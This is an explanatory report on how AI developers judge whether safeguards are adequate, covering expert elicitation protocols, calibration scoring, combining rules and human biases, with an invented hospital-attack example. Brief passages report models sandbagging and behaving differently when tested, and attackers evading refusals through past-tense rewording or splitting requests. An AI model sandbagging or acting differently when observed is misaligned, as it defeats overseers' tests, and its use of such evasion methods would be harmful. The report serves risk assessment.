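# Judging whether AI safeguards are adequate: expert elicitation, risk matrices and bow-tie analysis

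## The problem: deciding whether a safeguard is enough without data

Judging whether AI safeguards are adequate is part of risk management, the practice of finding possible harms, estimating their size and reducing them to a level that someone will accept. The task falls mainly to the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to their regulators. Both must decide whether a model's safeguards are enough to deal with harms that have rarely or never happened, such as a biological attack planned with the model's help. Because there are few past events to count, they rely on structured judgment: they use set procedures to ask experts for probabilities, rate risks by likelihood and severity on a grid, and draw diagrams that place safeguards between a cause and its consequences.

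These methods come from older industries. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from fields such as finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They urged AI developers to adopt these techniques but said they would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI.

Before a developer releases an AI model that could do harm, someone must decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped guide, describes several companies that faced this decision in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. They had to decide how much extra protection was enough without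 knowing whether the models would actually give novices that help.

### The terms

Koessler and Schuett list three definitions of "risk" from the main standards: the possibility of an undesired event, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the combination of a harm's probability with its severity. The second suits a company's general planning because it covers opportunities as well as losses. Safety engineers use the third, which is also the definition in the entry on *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary.

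Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within a given period or number of attempts. The unit matters because a one-in-a-hundred chance per year is a very different risk from a one-in-a-hundred chance per attempt. Severity is how bad the harm would be, measured in deaths, money or days without a working hospital.

Electropedia's entry on *hazard* (2013) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. For AI, the hazard is often an ability, such as a model's capacity to help someone carry out a cyberattack. It isn't always clear where one hazard stops and another begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, gives the example of goal misspecification, which means training a system on an objective that only roughly matches what its developers want. This could be a hazard by itself, or only in a system that is also superintelligent and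 scheming against its developers. The choice affects which safeguards are considered, since developers look for protection only against the hazards they have named.

A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches the results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 90% chance, about nine in ten of them happen.

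### Four judgments inside one decision

In safety engineering, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the usual order of work, a team identifies hazards, assesses and controls their risks, sets an acceptable level, and puts the results into a written argument. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the end of the process as a loop. If the risk is too high, the team adds safeguards and assesses it again, and only when the risk is acceptable does the product go out. Somebody going round that loop has to answer four questions:

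- Which safeguard acts on which path to harm?
- How much does it reduce the risk?
- How sure is anyone of that?
- Is the risk that remains acceptable?

A path is the chain of steps from hazard to harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe one in which criminals with moderate resources use AI to harvest email addresses at small and medium-sized firms, write malicious software and compose convincing phishing messages, then hold the firms' data to ransom. AI reduces the skill and time each step takes, so attacks become more frequent and more of them succeed. A safeguard acts at a particular point on the path, so a filter that catches requests for malicious software does not stop the phishing message, which may look like ordinary business correspondence. Bow-tie diagrams are designed to show this by drawing safeguards as barriers on separate paths.

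A safeguard that stops most casual users may stop few practised attackers, so an estimate of its effect means little unless it specifies the attacker. Where nobody can measure the effect, experts have to estimate it, and formal elicitation protocols set out how to question them and combine their answers.

Experts can give the same estimate with different degrees of confidence. Suppose two specialists both estimate that a safeguard stops 80% of attempts, but one would be surprised if the true figure were outside 75% to 85%, and the other would not be surprised if it were 30%. A cautious decision-maker should treat these estimates differently. How differently depends on whether the more confident specialist is well calibrated, which is hard to establish in a field where so few predictions can be checked against outcomes.

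Better data alone would not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is partly a question of values. Someone has to weigh benefits to users against harm to people who may never have used the model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation a public body, the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers have mostly set their own limits in published policies, sometimes with the help of risk matrices. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating those decisions before a release.

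A bare statement that the safeguards are "sufficient" combines the answers to all four questions, so an outside reader cannot tell which answer is weak.

### Why there are no frequencies to use

Much of the work of judging a seat belt or a pump is counting. Police forces and insurers record millions of road crashes, so an analyst can compare belted with unbelted passengers in similar crashes and estimate the effect of seat belts with a known margin of error. A manufacturer can run a batch of pumps until they fail and use the running times to predict how long the next batch will last, because the design and the physics stay the same.

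Rare disasters are harder to assess, but older industries can use data on component failures. Nuclear engineers, for example, have few meltdowns to count, but they have failure records for valves and pumps. Ziosi and colleagues describe the two standard tools for this kind of analysis. A fault tree traces an undesired event down to its root causes, and an event tree follows an initiating failure out to its possible outcomes. Bengio and colleagues write that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

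Data are lacking partly because severe events are few or absent. For loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control, Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while for risks that depend on future abilities it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. A record with no severe events is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the underlying rate is steady, three years without an event rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. That calculation assumes that someone would have noticed and recorded any event, but much AI incident reporting has been voluntary and patchy.

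Models also change faster than records accumulate. The best systems improve markedly from month to month, so a year of records on one model may describe a product that is no longer on the market. Even an unchanged model can become more capable in use. Ziosi and colleagues observe that its testers may have given it less computing time per answer, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for such changes, and that developers often fail to include one.

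Unlike a hazard such as ice on a road, people who want a model's help with a crime change their methods when a safeguard stops them. They reword a request or split it into steps that each look innocent. Researchers have got past safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. A measured block rate therefore applies only to the methods people were using at the time, and it probably overstates how well the safeguard will work afterwards.

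Tests before release can only partly replace a record of harm, because an AI model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability when evaluated, which is known as sandbagging. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. Tests can also miss problems when a model is not sandbagging. In one study Bengio and colleagues describe, language models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

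A developer has some data, such as counts of the requests its model refuses and the accounts it closes. These counts are plentiful near the start of a path to harm but run out towards the end, where the harm is severe, so the developer has to rely on judgment for the later steps. Deciding whether to wait for the missing data poses what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

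### What a list of safeguards leaves out

One way to begin is to list every proposed safeguard next to the risk it addresses. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), a team led from MIT, did a good part of this work by extracting 831 mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025. The documents included guidance from the US standards institute NIST, a draft of the EU code and a California bill that the governor vetoed. The team had hoped to use language models for much of the extraction, but the models sometimes omitted, merged or invented entries, so people did the final work.

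The team sorted all but 16 of the mitigations into four categories:

| Category | Mitigations | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | testing and auditing, data governance, monitoring after release |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | risk management, board oversight, rules for safety decisions |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | risk disclosure, documentation, incident reporting |
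| Technical and security | 101 | protection of model files, limits on model behaviour, content filters |

Only about one mitigation in eight is a technical or physical measure on the system itself. The largest group, testing and auditing, has 127 entries, and a test lowers a risk only if somebody acts on the result.

Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their mitigations to risks, two do so by implication and four not at all. Those seven account for 539 of the 831 entries. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative team called for a full map of mitigations to risks, arguing that an organisation worried about misinformation needs different measures from one worried about dangerous capabilities. Such a map would take a lot of work, since the group's companion catalogue of AI risks had passed 1,700 entries by December 2025, according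 to its *Repository Update* (2025).

Even a finished map would do little to settle whether a safeguard is adequate. One of the 13 documents pairs a control named "implement AI alignment validation system" with the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals against human ones. A developer learns from the pairing which risk the control is meant to address, but not at what point it would interrupt the harm, how often it would work, or what would be left over if it did. Saeri and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not evaluate the effectiveness, cost or interaction of the measures in it. They define a mitigation as something that makes a risk less likely or less damaging, but in practice a measure is included if that is its purpose, so the developer still doesn't know whether it reduces the risk.

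The missing interactions between safeguards matter most when a developer combines several, because two safeguards that fail against the same trick protect little better than one. A safeguard's name can also mislead. "Red teaming", in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses, covers many methods aimed at many threats, so two companies can tick the same entry after doing quite different things.

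Older industries have a rule of thumb that ranks inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions to users, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. Ziosi and colleagues try to apply this ranking to AI but have difficulty with its first category. Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data resembles safe design, but the evidence so far suggests that it can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers therefore cannot assume that the safeguard closest to the source of a hazard is the strongest.

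### A worked example: the hospital

The calculations from here on use one invented example. A developer offers a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers and which customers use over the internet. Attackers try to use it against hospital computer systems 200 times a year. An attempt is one campaign against one hospital, however many requests to the model it involves. The hazard is the model's ability to help attackers break in, and the harm is the locked patient records, cancelled operations and diverted ambulances that follow a successful break-in.

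The developer has three safeguards. The first is trained refusal, in which the model learns during training to decline requests for help with attacks. The second is a classifier, a separate program that screens each request and blocks those it rates as harmful. The third is account monitoring, in which software and staff review a customer's activity over days or weeks and close accounts that show a pattern of misuse. Monitoring can catch an attacker who splits the work into innocent-looking pieces, though perhaps only after the model has given some help.

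The 200 and every other number in this example are invented to make the sums easy to follow, and do not describe any real model, developer or hospital. A real developer would not have an exact figure like the 200, because it would see only the attempts that its safeguards caught. It would have to estimate how many others had passed through looking like ordinary work.

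## Obtaining and combining experts' probabilities

How a developer asks experts about a safeguard affects their answers. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for asking them, and it produces estimates, a measure of each expert's uncertainty and usually one combined answer. The European Food Safety Authority's handbook, *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), describes the process from defining the problem to documenting the result, and covers the Delphi, Sheffield and Cooke methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA, a newer relative of Delphi, to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

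### Preparing the questions and the panel

A full elicitation is slow. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) allows two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks for questioning one panel. It therefore makes sense to save the effort for the numbers that matter most, and O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a quick way to find them. The team gives every uncertain quantity a rough best estimate and a rough margin. It runs its risk calculation with every quantity at its best estimate, then repeats it with one quantity at a time moved to each end of its margin. It then asks the experts only about the quantities that noticeably change the result.

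Next comes the wording. Asked "How likely is a serious attack on a hospital with the model's help?", two experts could agree about the world and still give answers a hundred times apart, because one is thinking of any break-in over the next decade and the other of deaths next year. Hemming and colleagues want the time, the place, the units and the method of measurement in the question itself. For the hospital example, a usable version might read:

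*Take one attempt at random from the 200 that attackers will make over the next 12 months, with all three safeguards running. What is the probability that, within 30 days, the attempt forces a hospital to close its emergency department for at least 24 hours?*

Even this is ambiguous, since a hospital might close the department as a precaution and reopen it when the alarm proves false. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend a dry run with one or two specialists to catch such ambiguities. Hemming and colleagues also prefer to ask for frequencies where possible ("of 10,000 such attempts, how many?"), because people misread them less often than probabilities.

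According to Hemming and colleagues, publications, experience and peer recommendations help a team find candidate experts but are poor predictors of who will estimate well. A track record on closely related questions is a better predictor, but few candidates have one. Hemming and colleagues therefore recruit a varied group of 10 to 20 people, although adding people beyond 6 to 12 brings only small gains. Sheffield panels have four to eight members, fewer because the members have to talk to one another. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who would defer to another panellist, and would ask a famous expert with immovable opinions to submit those opinions in writing instead.

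Most specialists have never had to state a probability distribution, so they need training. O'Hagan recalls that EFSA's first attempt at a Delphi exercise with probabilities failed. The answers showed that the experts had either not read the emailed instructions or not understood them. Practice questions on the weather or share prices help, because the experts soon learn how well they did.

The guides differ on when experts should see background evidence. Sheffield facilitators compile a dossier and go through it with the experts before anyone estimates, so that experts do not rely on whatever comes to mind first. Hemming and colleagues hold such material back until after the first estimates, because experts tend to stay close to any number they have just read. O'Hagan writes that nobody can yet say which protocol is most accurate, because testing this would require many real experts and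 many questions whose answers later became known.

### Delphi, IDEA and Sheffield

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and answer again. After the last round, the organisers combine the answers statistically, often by taking the median. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains that anonymity and controlled feedback are meant to limit the influence of dominant people, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform.

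Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. Experts whose answers lie outside the middle half of the group's range must defend or reconsider them. An expert with unusual knowledge may therefore have to write an argument that isn't required of someone who guessed near the middle. Answers usually converge over the rounds, but convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because people also move towards the group when they are tired of explaining themselves. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

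Delphi also has no fixed threshold for consensus. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a guide for healthcare decisions, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) found definitions ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. EFSA's version avoids the problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance and averaging the experts' final distributions. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend Delphi to AI developers, partly because experts can take part remotely and anonymously. Anonymity is especially useful if some panel members work for the developer.

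The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first estimates alone, then sees everyone's answers under code names, discusses them with the help of a facilitator, and makes a second private estimate. The discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and share evidence, and nobody has to agree. For a quantity, the facilitator asks four things in this order:

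1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two

The extremes come first so that experts consider how the value could be very low or very high before they give a best guess. Suppose an expert is estimating the share of harmful requests that the hospital developer's classifier blocks. She gives a lowest value of 50%, a highest of 90% and a best guess of 80%, and is 60% confident that the range contains the true value. Another expert may be 95% confident in his range, so the analyst rescales all the ranges to a common level, say 90%. For the first expert, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60. The lower distance grows from 30 points to 45 and the upper from 10 to 15, so the range becomes 35% to 95%. The rescaling is crude, but experts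 can correct it in the second round. Hemming and colleagues keep the confidence question because earlier research found that experts were less overconfident when they had to set the level themselves.

When experts estimate the probability of a single event, as in the emergency-department question, they skip the fourth step, stating their confidence, because asking people how confident they are in a probability confuses them. The experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best probability.

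Hemming and colleagues illustrate the effect of discussion with a panel that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at Rib Reef, part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. In the first round every expert but one gave 0.50 or less, but the one exception raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The first-round median would have been no higher than 0.50, so much of the apparent improvement came from removing the distortion that one outlier had caused in the average.

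In the Sheffield method, the experts themselves produce the combined answer. Its developers, Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, publish the templates and software as SHELF. Each expert begins by privately choosing a range wide enough that a value outside it would be very surprising. If the expert would believe a report of a value just outside the range, they should widen it. The expert then picks a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. O'Hagan prefers quartiles to 5% and 95% limits because people are bad at judging extreme probabilities. When he asked course participants to plan a taxi journey to Heathrow, their first upper limit averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a time they were 95% sure of or "almost sure" of.

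The facilitator then reveals all the answers, and the experts explain why they differ, referring to the dossier. Finally, they agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This lets them settle on one distribution without giving up their own opinions, and O'Hagan reports that in his experience no group has failed to reach agreement.

When experts agree so reliably, their agreement deserves some scrutiny. In 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop for a project that the UK Department of Health had commissioned. Five experts judged how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They agreed on a 20% chance of a rise above 4%, although only one had put the chance below 25% beforehand. O'Hagan says they had their reasons but the written record omits them, so a reader would rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible.

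| Method | Contact between experts | Who produces the combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | written summaries between anonymous rounds | organisers, with a statistic such as the median |
| IDEA | discussion between two private rounds | analysts, usually with an average |
| Sheffield | discussion after a private round | the experts, by agreeing on one distribution |
| Cooke | none needed | analysts, with weights from test questions |

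Soares and colleagues suggest consensus methods when little is known and experts can learn from one another. They advise against these methods when the decision-maker needs to see how much the experts disagree, because consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow. Both conditions usually apply to a new AI hazard. A developer that wants experts to learn from discussion can still publish their individual estimates beside the group's answer, as Hemming and colleagues recommend for IDEA.

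### Cooke's classical model

Analysts can use Delphi, IDEA and Sheffield without testing how well the experts estimate. Roger Cooke's classical model tests this and uses the results to combine the experts' answers. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, called quantiles, which they believe the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

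The three quantiles create four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions the true answers should fall into them in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts the proportions *s* that actually occur and measures the gap between the two with the relative entropy:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero when the proportions match and grows as they diverge. With *M* seed questions, the calibration score, as TU Delft's *2.3.4 Computing calibration scores* sets it out, is:

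Calibration = 1 − F(2 × M × I(s, p))

Here F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is standard for testing whether counts differ from their expected values by more than chance would explain. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Observed | Contribution to I |
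|---|---|---|---|
| below the 5% quantile | 1 | 4 | 0.2 × ln(4/1) = 0.277 |
| between 5% and 50% | 9 | 6 | 0.3 × ln(6/9) = −0.122 |
| between 50% and 95% | 9 | 6 | 0.3 × ln(6/9) = −0.122 |
| above the 95% quantile | 1 | 4 | 0.2 × ln(4/1) = 0.277 |

The relative entropy is about 0.31, the test statistic is 2 × 20 × 0.31, or about 12.4, and the calibration score is about 0.006. Eight true values fell outside the expert's ranges, when only two should have, so this expert is badly overconfident. A second expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 would score about 0.62.

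Small differences between calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave identical ranges on ten seed questions and identical medians on six of them. On the other four, one expert's medians equalled the true values, yet that expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83. This happens because the score depends only on which interval the true value falls in, and a value exactly on the median is counted in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane therefore treat any score above about 0.05 as good calibration.

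An expert could earn a high calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. On a question where the possible answers span a known range, let *r* be the fraction of the range that each interval covers. Then:

Information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. In Hanea and Nane's examples for percentages, where the range is 0 to 100, quantiles of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2, and quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. The analyst averages this score over all the seed questions. If a question has no natural range, the analyst uses the lowest and highest values among the panel's answers (and the true answer, for a seed question), and usually extends that range by 10% at each end.

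An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. If the overconfident expert has an information score of 1.2 and the better calibrated one 0.55, the products are about 0.007 and 0.34, so the weights are about 2% and 98%, even though the overconfident expert's information score is more than twice as high. A cut-off of 0.05 would reduce that expert's weight to zero. Analysts often choose the cut-off that makes the combined answer score best on the seed questions. The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

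The main alternative to performance weighting is to weight all experts equally, which needs no seed questions and avoids offending anyone. Hanea and Nane report that performance weights have mostly scored better than equal weights in past studies, though their own comparison tests the weights on the same seed questions used to set them.

An important restriction for AI risk is that, in practice, the model handles quantities on a continuous scale, such as a block rate, and not yes-or-no events. Its designers proposed a version for events, but it needs many more seed questions and has seldom been used. An analyst can turn an event into a frequency, but very small frequencies create another problem. An expert who thinks that a safeguard almost never fails may give 0% as the 5th percentile, which would imply a 5% chance that the failure rate is below zero. Analysts usually fix this by adding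 a tiny number.

### How the combining rule can decide the verdict

Suppose the hospital developer asks five experts the emergency-department question, and their final answers are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The developer's limit is 1% per attempt, which is equivalent to two closures a year if there are 200 attempts a year.

| Rule | Combined probability | Expected closures a year | 1% limit |
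|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.6 | met |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | 0.6 | met |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.3% | 4.6 | broken |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the second rule, the analyst multiplies the five experts' odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. The experts' answers are the same in every row.

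One argument for the median, from Dalkey, is that it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. It is also hard to manipulate, since one extreme answer barely moves it. But for the same reason, it can fail to reflect a good warning. If the fifth expert had found a specific flaw in the safeguards and raised their estimate from 10% to 90%, the median would still be 0.3%.

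Dalkey notes that the arithmetic mean's error is never larger than the average error of the individuals. A better argument for using the mean in risk decisions is that, by probability theory, it equals the chance of a closure if the developer thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right. But most of that average comes from one person. Even if the other four had all answered zero, the mean would still be 2%, so one careless or strategic panellist can push the mean over the limit alone.

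An argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose a test of the safeguards goes badly and all five experts multiply their odds by ten. The geometric mean is then about 3.1% in either order. The arithmetic mean is about 13% if the experts update first and about 19% if the analyst averages first, and it is odd for the answer to depend on the order. The geometric mean also suits estimates that differ by factors of ten, because it treats 0.1% and 10% as roughly equally far from 1%. Its weakness is that it is sensitive to very low estimates. If the most optimistic expert had answered 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the combined figure would fall from 0.32% to 0.13%, and an answer of exactly zero would make it zero whatever the others believed.

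No theorem establishes which rule is best, and O'Hagan cites a 1985 result by Simon French that no fixed rule can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements at once. For a limit on expected harm, the arithmetic mean is the most defensible rule, provided that someone has first asked the expert who gave 10% for reasons and ruled out a misreading like the one a starfish panel might make. A developer should choose its rule before seeing the estimates. Cooke's method has the experts and the analyst commit in advance to how the answers will be combined.

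Combining ranges raises a similar problem. In Hanea and Nane's examples, one expert gives quantiles of 5%, 15% and 25%, and another gives 40%, 50% and 60%. Averaging the quantiles, as IDEA analysts usually do, produces a 90% range of 22.5% to 42.5%, although each expert sees only about a one-in-eight chance that the true value is in that range. Averaging the two distributions produces a range of about 6% to 59%, which preserves the disagreement. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge recent studies in which averaging quantiles performed poorly, but they keep the method for now because it is simple and participants understand it.

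### Seed questions and experts for AI risk

Good seed questions resemble the questions of interest, and their answers become known soon after the elicitation. Hanea and Nane consider predictions in the same subject best and questions about past events in a neighbouring subject a last resort. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 when there are up to 35 questions of interest.

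For AI safeguards, the seed questions that are easy to set cover the wrong subjects. A developer could ask what share of 500 harmful requests its classifier will block in next month's test, and check the answers within weeks. But someone who predicts test results well may know little about how criminals behave or how long a hospital can work without its records. Seeds on hospital attacks could come from unpublished incident reports, though most of those attacks would not have involved the model. There may be no past cases of severe harm from the model itself to ask about. Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects, so weights based on such seeds rest on the untested assumption that experts who do well on the seeds will also do well on the questions of interest.

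Secrecy and the fast pace of AI development make it even harder to write good seed questions, the questions with known answers used to score experts. The best data are often in the developer's own logs, and employees who have seen those data cannot be fairly tested on them. Questions about last year's model may already be out of date. Experts who score well may also still be biased on the question of interest, and Soares and colleagues warn that performance weights can give the most influence to experts who are well informed but biased.

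That warning applies to the developer's safeguards team, who probably know most about how the classifier fails and whose employer wants to release the model. Their knowledge is a reason to include them, but a panel made up only of them would persuade few outsiders. Hospital security staff and people who investigate ransomware know the later steps of the attack but may never have tried to get past a classifier. Murray and colleagues found so few people who know both AI and a particular risk that they also tried language models as estimators. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists as one of the obstacles to modelling AI risk. It adds that the EU's code of practice requires "state of the art" methods for such modelling, although the field has not agreed on what those are.

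One way to deal with the shortage is to split the question. The developer's engineers and outside testers estimate how often each safeguard fails, and the hospital specialists estimate what happens after a break-in. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels, each with its own seed questions, for problems that cross disciplines. But the estimates can be multiplied only if each is conditional on the step before it. A classifier that blocks 90% of all harmful requests may block a much smaller share of those that have already got past the model's trained refusal, because the same disguise may work on both. The engineers therefore need to estimate the share it blocks of the requests that got past the refusal. O'Hagan warns that conditional questions are appreciably harder for experts, and that there is almost no research on which forms of them people answer reliably.

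## How accurate expert judgment has been

Delphi, IDEA, Sheffield and Cooke's model all include steps meant to correct known errors in human judgment. Psychologists have measured those errors since the 1960s, mostly with questions whose answers they already knew. Tests on real hazards are much rarer. In the only direct test for AI, 77 forecasters predicted how much language models would help novices in a biology laboratory.

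### Errors that affect estimates of safeguards

When people give a range for an unknown quantity, they usually make it too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa, in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (written in 1969, published in 1982), asked students to give ranges they were 98% sure contained the true values of quantities such as annual US egg production. Only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but before any training about 34% did. A developer that plans for the worst value in its experts' ranges can therefore expect worse values far more often than the experts think.

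People's estimates also stay close to any number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the number 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated other anchoring experiments with 36 groups of participants and found effects at least as large as the original ones.

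Expertise gives little protection against anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents and business students value a house after inspecting it and reading a brochure with either a high or a low asking price. By Kahneman's later calculation, the agents' valuations moved by 41% of the gap between the two asking prices, and the students' by 48%. If the hospital developer mentions in its questionnaire that the classifier blocked 95% of requests in last month's test, the panel will probably give answers near 95%, even for attackers who behave nothing like those in the test.

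A third error is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman named availability. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how often various causes of death occurred in the United States. Participants judged that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed roughly 15 times as many. They also rated murder about as common as death from stroke, though strokes killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers report murders and accidents but seldom strokes. Similarly, a published trick for getting past a model's refusals is easier to remember than an attack that went unnoticed because the attacker passed the work off as routine system administration.

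Experts who work from a list of failure paths tend to forget the paths that are not on it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for causes such as the battery, fuel system and ignition, and a last branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full diagram put about 8% under "all other problems". Another group saw a version without three of the main branches. Their causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have raised its share to about 47%, but this group put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Some participants may have counted the missing causes under the remaining branches, but a developer who did the same would still think the diagram was nearly complete.

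With the same percentages, this error could change the decision in the hospital example. Suppose the true chance that an attempt closes an emergency department is 1.5%, and that paths missing from the developer's diagram account for 47% of it. The panel correctly estimates the listed paths at 0.8%. If it allows 14% of the total for everything else, its estimate of the total is 0.8% ÷ 0.86, or about 0.93%. The developer would wrongly conclude that the risk is within its 1% limit.

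Unlike these four errors, motivational bias arises only when the estimator benefits from a particular answer, though it does not require dishonesty. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both privately predicted the judge's award, with a cash bonus for being close. When participants knew their roles before reading the file, plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900. The bonus did not remove the bias, which seems to arise largely while people read the evidence. A developer's employees always know their role before they read the test results, so asking them to be objective when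 they give an estimate probably comes too late.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's engineers and managers disagreed widely about the risk of flying the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* accident, which killed all seven crew members. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

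The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two of them, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. That is one loss in about 68 flights, though with only two losses, the record is consistent with an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. But the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, compared with 39% at the engineers' 1 in 100.

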